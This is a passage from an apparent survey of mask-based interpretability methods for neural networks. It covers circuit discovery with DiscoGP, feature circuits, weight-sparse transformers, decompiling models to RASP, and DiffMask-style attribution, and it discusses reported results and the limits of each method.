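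They also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and trained a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped little, though those for similar tasks overlapped more. Grafting the weights selected by one task's mask mainly helped that task and similar ones. Combining the masks for a group of tasks recovered about 70% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added on those tasks, even though no mask had been trained to work with the others.

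### Masking weights and edges together

In the toy network, DiscoGP's joint mask could remove the edge from the head to the MLP and reduce the head to the few weights it needs to copy a name. Yu and colleagues call the result a *sheaf*, a set of edges and weights that can do the task when everything else is set to zero.

DiscoGP trains the two masks with the gates and sparsity term described earlier. The loss also increases if the sheaf's answer differs from the full model's, or if the rest of the model can still do the task. After training, DiscoGP removes any component with no weights left, then traces backwards from the output to remove edges that no longer contribute.

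Yu and colleagues tested it in GPT-2 small on IOI, six kinds of grammatical agreement and 12 kinds of facts. They report that the sheaves preserve 93–100% of the model's performance with 1–7% of its weights and connections. For IOI, the sheaf reached 100% accuracy with 1.79% of the weights and 2.03% of the connections.

The 93% is the average for facts on the prompts used to train the masks. Results were often much worse on held-out prompts, even though Yu and colleagues included only prompts that the full model answers correctly. For questions about capital cities, accuracy was 91.1% on training prompts and 69.2% on held-out prompts. When the prompt named the capital and asked what it was the capital of, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 57.7%. The sheaf for manufacturers dropped only from 99.4% to 95.6%, but its prompts can contain the answer, as in "Honda RA272 is produced by". A likely explanation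 is that a general operation such as copying also works on new prompts, while recalling a particular capital requires weights that the mask discards if that capital is missing from the training prompts.

Yu and colleagues merged the masks for two kinds of grammatical agreement, and the combined sheaf scored between 80% and 100% on each. They also compared two tasks whose sentences have similar templates. In one, the model chooses between "herself" and "himself" to match gender, and in the other, between "herself" and "themselves" to match number. The sheaves for these tasks shared 18.3% of their edges but only 0.91% of their weights. Yu and colleagues conjecture from this that weights store information while edges guide how the model uses it.

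The low weight overlap is weak evidence for that idea. It is close to the roughly 0.7% that two random weight masks of these sizes would share, but Bayazit and colleagues' masks overlapped by only a few percent even when they targeted the same facts. Interpreting the difference between the two tasks would require knowing how much the weights and edges overlap when DiscoGP runs twice on one task.

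*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* applies DiscoGP to HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0, two models that turn speech into vectors. Neither model predicts a next word, so the study adds a small classifier that reads the vectors. These are some of the accuracies on held-out recordings:

| Task | Model | Full model | Sheaf | Weights kept | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
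| Vowels | HuBERT | 79.8% | 89.2% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Vowels | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 55.3% | 85.6% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Spoken keywords | HuBERT | 97.8% | 91.4% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Spoken keywords | Wav2Vec 2.0 | 89.8% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 1.6% |

The sheaf outperforms the full model in three of these four cases, by 30 points for vowels in Wav2Vec 2.0. It may therefore be as poor a guide to the full model as Kumon and Yanaka's translation subnetwork was to theirs. According to the study, training the masks gives the model some capacity to adapt, as fine-tuning does. Masks on untrained networks also scored well above chance, though usually below masks on the pretrained models. The sheaf's accuracy therefore comes partly from the pretrained weights and partly from the search for a mask.

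The study also reduces DiscoGP's memory use. For queries, keys and values, keeping only the edges from the current and previous layers had little effect on most tasks. Restricting the edges into MLPs in the same way reduced vowel accuracy in HuBERT to 42.2%, so the long-range connections to MLPs appear to matter more.

### Whether a needed weight stores the fact

Bayazit and colleagues hypothesize that a limited subset of weights encodes each fact. They found that removing certain weights stops GPT-2 small from expressing facts. Those weights are therefore important to the model's answers, but they may not be where the facts are stored.

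A case from a larger model illustrates the difference. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing one attention head from the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B lowered its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, from 60.4% to 23.7%, which is no better than guessing. Yet its score on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge did not fall, and its arithmetic score fell by only 1.3 points. The model probably needs this head to process questions in a particular format, since one head in the first layer is unlikely to hold the knowledge for all of MMLU but not for ARC-Challenge.

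The controls in Bayazit and colleagues' loss make that explanation less likely for their masks, since other facts in the same sentence format survive. Redundancy is a harder problem. Suppose ten weights each add 1 to the score of "building" after "A house is a", and the best wrong word scores 7.5. Removing any three of these weights changes the answer, because the score of "building" falls to 7. There are 120 such sets of three, and the sparsity penalty is the same for all of them. Two searches could return sets with no weight in common, and removing both sets would lower the score further, to 4. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated their search, the sets they found likewise overlapped little, and removing them together had a stronger effect. In the example, removing either set is enough to suppress the fact, but the fact is no more stored in those three weights than in the other seven.

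The size of the masks is also evidence against a literal reading. In GPT-2 small, 1.4% of the gated weights is about 600,000, and each set has at most 19 facts. Many of these weights could help read the sentence, retrieve related words or raise the score of the right answer, and others may be in the mask only because changing them disrupts the target sentences.

Grafting is a more direct test because it puts weights into a model that lacks the skill. If a few thousand fine-tuned values give the pretrained model that skill, they must carry much of what fine-tuning added. But they don't contain the whole skill. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the weights failed without retraining. The graft adapts the pretrained model's existing abilities to the new task. A comparable test for facts would be to copy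 the marked weights into a model that doesn't know those facts and check whether it then answers correctly, including when the questions are rephrased.

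## Masking features and sparse models to get readable circuits

A circuit can be small and still hard to read. Bhaskar and colleagues cut CodeLlama-13B down to 1,464 edges, then explained only two heads. One reason is that a head or neuron usually takes part in many unrelated computations, so knowing that it is in a circuit tells us little about what it does there. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers have responded by masking units that correspond better to single concepts, by training models that keep concepts separate, and by translating the masked model into a program.

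### Masks over autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds an activation vector by combining a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions latents, and many of them each respond to one recognizable concept, such as a repeated word.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses one autoencoder for each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Together the autoencoders have 425,984 candidate latents, while the model has 239,616 MLP neurons and a total of 234 attention heads and MLPs. But most latents are zero on any given prompt, and only about 10,700 to 31,100 differ between a prompt and its counterfactual.

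Marks and colleagues introduced circuits of latents in 2024. They put autoencoders on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer. Instead of training masks, they estimated each latent's effect from gradients and kept the latents above a threshold. Autoencoders rebuild activations imperfectly, and their combined errors would nearly destroy the model's performance, so the team added each error back as an extra, uninterpretable node. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits they actually interpreted have a faithfulness of only 0.21.

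Error nodes also distort comparisons between circuits. In the extreme case, an autoencoder that reconstructs none of the activation leaves all of it in the error node. The circuit can then match the model perfectly without any latents, even though it explains nothing about the model.

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, Caples and colleagues (2025) left out the error nodes and used only four autoencoders, placed about ten layers apart on the residual stream. Layers after an autoencoder receive information from earlier layers only through this stream, so all of that information has to pass through the autoencoder's latents. The older method, which covers every layer, would need 240 autoencoders for an 80-layer model.

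Their prompts follow templates, so each token position has a fixed role and can have its own gates. Let $f_{kt}$ be the activation of latent $k$ at position $t$, $\bar f_{kt}$ its average there over the task's prompts, and $d_k$ its direction. With gates $z_{kt}$ and a fixed offset $b$, the vector passed to the next layer is

$$\hat x_t = b + \sum_k \big[z_{kt}\,f_{kt} + (1-z_{kt})\,\bar f_{kt}\big]\,d_k.$$

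Caples and colleagues train the gates by continuous sparsification, with a loss that penalizes the gap between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's. The sparsity penalty removes any latent that is equally active on every prompt, such as one that indicates Python code.

One of the resulting circuits reached 95% faithfulness with fewer than 20 latents in total, or under five per autoencoder on average. Masks did better than gradient scores on all four tasks, though the two were close on subject-verb agreement. The largest gap was on a task about Python dictionaries, where the model must predict the start of a stored value, or "Traceback", the first word of an error message, if the key is missing. On that task, circuits chosen by gradient scores recovered less than half of the model's performance.

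The dictionary circuit relied heavily on latents that detect repeated tokens. If the requested name has appeared before, the model returns a value; otherwise it predicts an error. But these latents respond to any repetition, including a name stored as a value. Caples and colleagues therefore wrote a dictionary with ages as keys and names as values, then asked for "Ethan". The correct continuation was "Traceback", but the full model gave it a probability of 7.8% and gave 66% to "1", the first digit of Ethan's age.

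The circuit predicted an error on a new kind of prompt, which is good evidence that it captured something the model uses. The mechanism is still uncertain, since reversing a dictionary might cause the error for other reasons. A useful control would be a reversed dictionary without the requested name, where the repetition account predicts "Traceback".

For subject-verb agreement, Caples and colleagues removed random groups of 14 latents from a 55-latent circuit and from the full model, and performance often fell by similar amounts in both. Removing all 55 reduced the full model to chance. Across ten masks trained with different sparsity penalties, most latents in the smaller circuits also appeared in the larger ones. This shows that the circuits are stable when the penalty changes, which is a weaker result than stability across random starting points.

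The main drawback of using so few autoencoders is that the circuit shows which information the model needs at four depths but not how the model computes it between those depths. A feature that the model computes early and uses late also has to appear in every autoencoder in between. On IOI, each name needed latents at all four depths, which made the circuit large and hard to analyse.

Autoencoders may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of autoencoder latents.

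### Models with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models whose own parts are easier to interpret, rather than using an autoencoder to approximately describe a finished model. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models start dense and become sparser during training, and the sparsest end up with only about one nonzero weight in 1,000. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, called channels, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

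The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wrote 20 tasks that each offer two possible next tokens, such as a closing single or double quote, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task. A node is one neuron, one coordinate of a query, key or value, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel, which is much finer than a node in Edge Pruning. The mask covers only the nodes, and each nonzero weight between two remaining nodes is an edge.

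The gates use a straight-through estimator without random noise: each is open if its parameter $\tau$ is above zero and shut otherwise, and the backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid with temperature $T$. The appendix of Gao and colleagues gives the rest of the procedure:

1. Start the parameters slightly above zero, with a little noise, so that nearly all gates are open.
2. Run the model with the same mask on every prompt and token. A shut gate fixes its node at the node's average activation over the pretraining data (mean ablation).
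3. Minimize the error on the task plus a penalty on the number of open gates. After each step, clamp every $\tau$ to between −1 and 1.
4. After training, search for the number of nodes at which the task loss is exactly 0.15.
5. Fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores, because its probabilities are often badly calibrated.

Clamping makes it easier for a shut gate to reopen. At $T = 1$, the slope is 0.25 at the threshold and 0.20 at either end of the range, so a gate that has shut completely keeps most of its gradient. A loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token, since $e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$. Good settings were hard to find, and Gao and colleagues ran 256 pruning jobs for each combination of model and task. They also tried hard concrete gates but could not improve on this method.

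The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those from dense models with the same pretraining loss. Shutting off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the full model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

### Closing a string in nine edges

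The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It takes two steps to look back at the token that opened the string and choose the matching quote.

First, two neurons in the earliest MLP respond to the opening quote and write to two residual channels. One channel is positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.

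Second, an attention head in layer 10 uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to whichever position has a large key. Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 6 and 20 other tokens get 0. The head exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, which gives the quote a weight of

$$\frac{e^6}{e^6 + 20} \approx 0.95.$$

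If the value is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs about +0.95 or −0.95. The sign then raises the score of the matching closing quote.

This is a complete account of how the pruned model does the task, down to individual weights, but producing it wasn't fully automatic. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of the three circuits they interpreted, and removed by hand some nodes that the algorithm had left in. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them, so those parts may have other uses on other text.

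A second circuit determines whether a list closes with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Long lists could therefore cause errors, since two open brackets among 40 tokens give the same average, 0.05, as one among 20. The unpruned model did close long nested lists with too few brackets, and Gao and colleagues found the same weakness in dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment caused the opposite error. But this simple description of the circuit leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

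*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) mostly replicated the difference in circuit size, using two-layer models trained on stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits for choosing a pronoun and for a simplified IOI task, but only two of the three sparse models did on a task about question marks. In a readable pronoun circuit, one head attends equally to every token, but the same head in the full model attends strongly to the name. The pruned model therefore computes the answer in a simpler way than the full model. Drori replaced removed nodes with zeros instead of averages, so the result does not apply directly to the quote circuit.

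Other research suggests that sparse models are easier to interpret even without a learned mask. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial fraction of individual nonzero weights, far more than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes another model designed for interpretability and finds its circuits by ranking neurons and searching over combinations. In 14 of 15 additional examples, circuits of at most 50 neurons reached 95% of the full model's probability for the next token, with a median of 12 neurons.

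Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of equal ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense matrices. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, so they also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This worked less well on a second task, and both tests used models with only four layers.

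### From a masked model to a program

Even a readable circuit usually describes a model's behaviour on only one kind of prompt. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses masks to extract a program that covers inputs of any length up to the model's limit. RASP is a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. At each position, a RASP program selects earlier positions, combines their information, and transforms the result.

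Any transformer of the right type can be translated exactly into this version of RASP if its layer normalization can be made linear. Layer normalization rescales each vector by its own spread, but the translation needs a fixed scale. The resulting program has a separate variable for every path through the model. In a model with four layers of four heads, the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20,000. Each head needs a line for every pair of variables it might compare, so the full program has 16,201,616 lines.

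Huang and colleagues avoid writing all of this out by pruning in stages:

1. Train gates on the edges between heads, MLPs and the output, using uniform gradient sampling and a KL divergence loss. A shut edge carries a learned constant (optimal ablation). The same training fits the fixed scales for layer normalization.
2. Split the remaining edges into complete paths from the input, and train a gate for each path.
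3. Split each attention score into its separate comparisons. For example, if a query and a key both contain token and position information, there are four products, each with its own gate.

They then replace the learned matrices with simple named operations wherever this preserves the model's answers. For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, the program shrinks from 16 million lines to three. The three lines compute each symbol's share of the string, use the shares as scores, and turn the scores into a prediction.

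The program for copying a list that has no repeated items is slightly longer. At each position, it records the previous token, then it finds the position whose previous token matches the current one. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the model has just written 23, the matching position holds 6, so 6 comes next. The program does this with one general rule, whereas an edge circuit would need connections from every position where the match might be.

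Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. They counted a translation as successful if the program matched the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. Among tasks where a model generalized to longer inputs, translation succeeded for all eight algorithmic tasks and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules). It failed for the other five languages because layer normalization could not be made linear. Translation also failed on all six tasks where no model generalized, which fits the idea that those models had not learned a short algorithm.

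To see how much the result depends on training, they trained ten models per task from different random seeds. These are four of the eight tasks:

| Task | Models translated | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent symbol | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of bits | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Copying without repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |

On the first task, ten models had seven different circuits among them but the same program, because a program does not specify which head or layer performs a step. This fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' evidence that different circuits can share a mechanism.

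The programs still take work to read, because named operations replaced only 34% of the attention comparisons, 30% of the output steps and 19% of the MLP steps. A person has to interpret the others from their inputs and outputs. The models had at most four layers, and each learned one artificial task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model could be written as a short program, but suggest that one might contain short programs for particular tasks.

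## Masking inputs and hidden states to explain single predictions

The circuits and programs described so far cover a whole class of prompts. A user may instead want to know which words in one prompt led to one answer. Putting a gate on every token and searching for the smallest set that preserves the answer can give a misleading explanation, even when the search finds that set.

### The trouble with fitting a mask to one example

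Suppose a model receives the digits 8, 3, 1, 8, 5, 8 and has to decide whether there are more 8s than 1s. To answer such questions reliably, it must count both digits. But the smallest input that preserves the answer is a single 8, since that input has one 8 and no 1s. If the right answer were no, a search for the smallest input could remove every digit.

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) call this *hindsight bias*. Once the answer is fixed, a search can find tokens that are enough to produce it, even if the model also used others. A better optimizer doesn't help, because the single 8 is a correct solution to a search that doesn't require finding every token the model used.

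One response, used in *LLM Explainability via Attributive Masking Learning*, is to train a mask so that the answer stays the same when only the selected tokens remain and changes when only the others remain. A mask that selects only one 8 fails the second test, because the remaining digits still include two 8s and one 1. A mask that selects all three 8s passes both tests, but it omits the 1 that the model had to count.

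### How DiffMask predicts a mask

De Cao and colleagues' method, DiffMask, trains a small network on many examples to predict the gates. This network uses the model's hidden states, the vectors that the model computes for each token at each layer. For a chosen layer $\ell$, the method works as follows:

1. Run the frozen model and store each token's hidden states up to layer $\ell$, counting the embeddings as layer 0.
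2. At every layer $k$ up to $\ell$, feed token $i$'s embedding and hidden state to a small classifier, which sets the parameter of a hard concrete gate $v_i^{(k)}$.
3. Multiply the token's gates together, so that a zero at any layer removes it: $z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{\ell} v_i^{(k)}$.
4. Replace the embedding $x_i$ with $\hat x_i = z_i\,x_i + (1-z_i)\,b$, where $b$ is a learned baseline vector.
5. Run the model on the masked input and compare its output $\hat y$ with the original output $y$.

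Training removes as many tokens as possible while keeping the divergence between the two outputs below a margin $m$. With $\phi$ for the classifiers' parameters, the objective is

$$\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\min_{\phi,\,b}\;\sum_x \Big[\mathbb{E}\,\|z\|_0 + \lambda\,\big(D(y\,\|\,\hat y) - m\big)\Big].$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the divergence exceeds $m$, which increases the penalty for errors, and falls once the divergence is below $m$. A token's final score is the probability that its gate is not zero.

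The digit task shows why this limits hindsight bias. The model's first layer combines each digit with the query but not with the other digits, so all three 8s have the same hidden state and the classifier has to give them the same gate parameter. The classifier could remove every 1 from this sequence without changing the prediction, but that rule would fail on sequences with more 1s than 8s, so it has to keep both digits to work on every sequence.

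Restricting the classifiers to lower layers also matters because a classifier with access to the final layer could first recover the model's answer and then select tokens that fit it. DiffMask therefore protects less against this when $\ell$ is near the top of the model.

The baseline vector also has to be shared across examples. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the gates and the baseline to a single sentence in a sentiment model, the method replaced every hidden state at whichever layer they masked, because the baseline alone had learned to produce that sentence's label.

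### Two tasks with known answers

De Cao and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on the digit task that answered more than 99% of test questions correctly. The network's first layer clearly separates the queried digits from the others, so a faithful method should assign equal importance to the hidden states of all queried digits. They measured each method's distance from this standard with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap. DiffMask scored 0.00, while exact search and three earlier attribution methods scored between 0.18 and 0.27. When DiffMask could use only the embeddings, it kept all the digits, because a digit's embedding contains no information about the query.

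In *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020) isolated the effect of predicting the mask. Their method, GraphMask, gates the edges along which a graph neural network's nodes exchange messages. In their test, the network had to decide whether a graph had more edges of one colour than of another. A correct explanation keeps every edge of those two colours. In the results below, precision is the percentage of kept edges that belong in the explanation, recall is the percentage of the explanation's edges that the method kept, and F1 combines the two.

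| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer (soft gates fitted per example) | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted per example | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, predicted | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

Both versions of GraphMask use the same kind of gate and the same objective, so the rise from 41.2 to 99.4 comes from predicting the mask. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, also did well, but it needed a cut-off tuned on examples with known answers.

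The difference also appeared in a three-layer network that answers questions about several documents. The predicted masks kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. Masks fitted separately to each example had 0.4% of their edges in the bottom layer and 91% in the top one. Yet removing the whole bottom layer lowered accuracy by 26%, compared with 7% for the top layer, which supports the predicted masks.

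### Sentiment and question answering

De Cao and colleagues next tested the optimizer on a small sentiment classifier, fitting a mask to each sentence and comparing the results with exact search. Their gates found an optimal mask for 33% of the sentences, while REINFORCE, the noisy method that weights the whole loss by each coin toss, found one for 9%. This comparison tests only how well the gates search, because the optimal masks themselves suffer from hindsight bias.

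They then applied the full method to a 12-layer BERT trained to classify the sentiment of sentences. Removing 46.3% of the input tokens changed its F1 score from 37.9% to 38.3%. The scores were stable across five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05. DiffMask usually removed determiners, pronouns and punctuation, and kept adjectives and nouns.

A second version of DiffMask gates the hidden states at one layer and reruns the layers above it. The two markers that BERT adds at the start and end of its input were dispensable as input tokens, but their hidden states were the most important of all. BERT can apparently infer the markers from context and then use their positions to collect information from the sentence. The classifier's output depends directly on the start marker's final hidden state, so that state should rank highest. DiffMask ranked it highest on 99% of validation examples,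 compared with 71% for an information bottleneck method by Schulz and colleagues.

The question-answering model was a 24-layer BERT that marks the answer in a passage. One question was where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. In the passage, they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott, and there were also details of where the Panthers practised and stayed. Exact search kept essentially only the answer and dropped even the question. Averaged over layers, DiffMask kept the question, the verb "practice" in both sentences, and every place that could be the answer. It discarded the Santa Clara Marriott only when it could use layers 13 to 16.

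Across the validation set, DiffMask could remove more than 95% of tokens at higher layers while almost always preserving over 90% of the model's original predictions. When BERT answered wrongly, DiffMask still kept the tokens of the right answer about 60% of the time, which suggests that this answer was still a candidate in the model's computation. These examples have no known explanation, so the comparison with earlier methods here relies on a few cases.

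De Cao and colleagues interpret the layer at which a token becomes removable as the point where the model "knows" that the token is irrelevant. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the classifier, like any probe, may itself have learned to compute which tokens are irrelevant. The masked run also removes the token from the start, so it doesn't test whether the model stops using the token after layer 13.

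### When the mask gives away the answer

A predicted mask can also convey the answer through its pattern of open gates. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined L2X, a method that trains a mask network together with a new classifier. On images of handwritten digits, L2X reached 96% accuracy while showing the classifier only one pixel per image. The mask network can recognize the digit first, then keep one particular pixel for a 3 and another for a 7, and the classifier learns which pixel stands for which digit. Jethani and colleagues prove that this encoding is the best solution under joint training if the label follows exactly from the input, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of features kept.

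The proof doesn't apply to DiffMask, where the model is frozen and can't learn a code. But a sentence full of baseline vectors is unlike the model's training data, and a mask network might still exploit how the model reacts to it. For jointly trained networks, *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) replaces each removed feature with a random draw from that feature's values in the data. This makes removed features hard to recognize, and the experiments showed no leakage.

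Gates that never reach exactly zero can also leak information. In *What You Read is What You Classify*, Berman, Merritt and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict masks for a frozen classifier of DNA sequences. Each gate scales a token's embedding by a value between 0 and 1. The classifier distinguished four broad groups of organisms with 99.05% accuracy on full sequences and 98.39% with the masks. Rounding the gates to 0 or 1 lowered accuracy to 76.42%, although about two thirds of the tokens stayed on. Tokens with low gates had probably still been contributing to the predictions. DiffMask's hard concrete gates reduce this problem because they often return exact zeros during training.

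Predicting masks reduces accuracy on some inputs, because one network has to predict the masks for all of them. *Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) proposes detecting the inputs on which a predicted explanation is poor and using that explanation as the initial guess for a better one.

### Choosing neurons and the values to give them

De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, use similar gates to change an answer instead of preserving it. They studied an LSTM language model with 1,300 hidden neurons. The aim was to find a few neurons that, when overwritten, would make the model prefer a singular verb to a plural one, or "she" to "he" after an occupation such as "economist". If $h$ is the hidden state at one token, the altered state is

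$$\hat h = (1-m)\odot h + m \odot b.$$

An open gate in $m$ marks a neuron for overwriting, and $b$ holds the new values. Training learns both by minimizing the ratio

$$\frac{p(\text{word the model originally prefers})}{p(\text{alternative})}$$

under a limit on the number of open gates. The intervention succeeds when the ratio falls below 1. An added KL term discourages changes to the model's other predictions. Unlike in DiffMask, a single mask serves every sentence in the task.

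They changed the neurons either only at the sentence's subject or at every token before the word being predicted:

| Task | Tokens changed | Success rate | Neurons | KL from original predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | subject | 88.8% | 5.0 | 0.032 |
| Number agreement | every token | 99.3% | 3.3 | 0.075 |
| Gender | subject | 95.8% | 5.7 | 0.009 |
| Gender | every token | 100% | 3.3 | 0.075 |

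The neuron counts are averages over three runs. In a separate comparison on changes at the subject, the learned mask took half an hour and reached 92.3% success with 4.3 neurons. REINFORCE took 3.6 hours to reach 87.6% with 6.0 neurons. It could reach 100%, but only with 20 neurons.

Lakretz and colleagues had found two neurons for grammatical number, 776 and 988, by setting neurons to zero one at a time. A mask applied at every token selected neuron 776 in all 25 runs and neuron 988 in 44% of them, along with four neurons that the earlier search had missed. A mask applied only at the subject selected neither 776 nor 988. De Cao and colleagues suggest that the neurons selected at the subject start a memory that other parts of the network then maintain.

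They also conclude that the selected neurons play no other discernible role, which goes beyond the evidence. The test sentences came from templates with small vocabularies, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary text. For number agreement at every token, leaving out the KL term raised the divergence from 0.075 to 0.208, so the same task has solutions that disturb other predictions much more.

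Another doubt is that many of the learned values are close to −1 or 1, the limits of an LSTM's hidden state, which the model may rarely reach on its own. The mask selected neuron 288 in every run for gender at the subject, with learned values of −1.00 for "he" and −0.89 for "she". These values are so similar that the neuron probably supports the intervention without representing gender. A successful intervention identifies neurons that can control the answer, but they may not be the ones that normally determine it.

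*HyperDAS* (2025) trains a network to select which token's hidden state to change in each prompt. In the middle layers, the network consistently selected the name of the entity in question, but in deeper layers it selected unintuitive positions, such as punctuation in structured text, where earlier research had not found the relevant information.

### From one prompt to a whole task

A circuit mask normally has the same gates for every prompt in a task, so training favours components that help on many prompts. DiffMask uses one mask network for all examples, but the gates change with the prompt. Its token masks show which inputs an answer depends on, but not how the model combines them.

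*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) combines features of both approaches. It learns one ranking of components for a whole task, but some versions rank each neuron separately at each token position. At every training step, the method draws a random budget $k$ and shifts all the scores by the same amount so that the gates add up to $k$. This replaces the sparsity penalty and yields masks of every size from one run.

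Other recent methods also learn across examples, but they predict the effect of removing parts of the input rather than predicting a mask. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn one coefficient for each attention head in a language model. To score a passage, they multiply the attention it receives from the generated answer in each head by that head's coefficient, then add the results. They fit the coefficients to the measured effects of removing random passages in a training set, so explaining a new answer requires no further removals. The scores were about as reliable as those from methods that repeat the removals for every answer, and took several times less computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention in a similar way to predict which image regions influence each span of a model's reasoning.

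Finding the edges behind a single answer is harder. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) ranked edges with a refined version of attribution patching. In GPT-2 small, 1,000-edge circuits found from one IOI prompt recovered on average less than half of the model's performance on that prompt. A circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the difference partly to noise in the gradients, which averages out over many prompts.

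The usual faithfulness ratio is also unstable on single prompts. On one multiple-choice question, the full model scored −0.04, the counterfactual run −0.16 and a circuit 0.10. The ratio is about 2.15, because the circuit's score is divided by a gap of only 0.12. Wu and Barez instead use

$$1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{counterfactual run})}\right|,\;1\right),$$

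which gives this circuit a score of 0.

One way to find better circuits is to write nine paraphrases of each question, build a circuit from each version, and keep the one that best matches the model on the original question. On questions from MMLU, circuits found this way reached an average score of 0.6 with 1.3% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's edges. Without the paraphrases, circuits needed 51.7% of the edges to reach that score.

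Choosing the best of ten circuits by its score on the question it explains can reintroduce hindsight bias, since one of them may reproduce the answer by luck. Wu and Barez checked for this on an IOI prompt by comparing circuits of 500 edges from different versions of the prompt with a circuit for the whole task. All of them shared 66 edges, far more than random selection would produce, so the search found some common structure. The other 434 edges in each circuit varied at least partly with the wording, even though every version required the same operation.

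## Choosing what replaces a removed part

When a closed gate removes a part, the components downstream still need a value in place of its output. Edge Pruning uses the part's output on a counterfactual prompt, DiscoGP uses zero, and Gao and colleagues use an average. The optimizer keeps the parts that the behaviour needs under that replacement, so a different replacement can produce a different circuit.

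### Five replacements

$A(x)$ denotes a component's output on prompt $x$. Each common kind of ablation tests whether the circuit can do the task under a different condition.

| Ablation | Replacement for $A(x)$ | What the rest of the network does during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | contributes nothing |
| Mean | average of $A$ over a set of prompts | gives its usual output, whatever the prompt |
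| Resampled | $A(x')$ for a random other prompt $x'$ | responds to an unrelated prompt |
| Counterfactual | $A(\tilde x)$ for the paired prompt $\tilde x$ | responds to a nearly identical prompt with a different answer |
| Optimal | the constant with the lowest expected loss | holds the most helpful fixed values |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into its average and its deviation from that average on a given prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. An average over IOI prompts can therefore still indicate that a name should come next. An average over general text, which Gao and colleagues use, contains much less of this information, so "mean ablation" is fully defined only when the set of prompts is specified.

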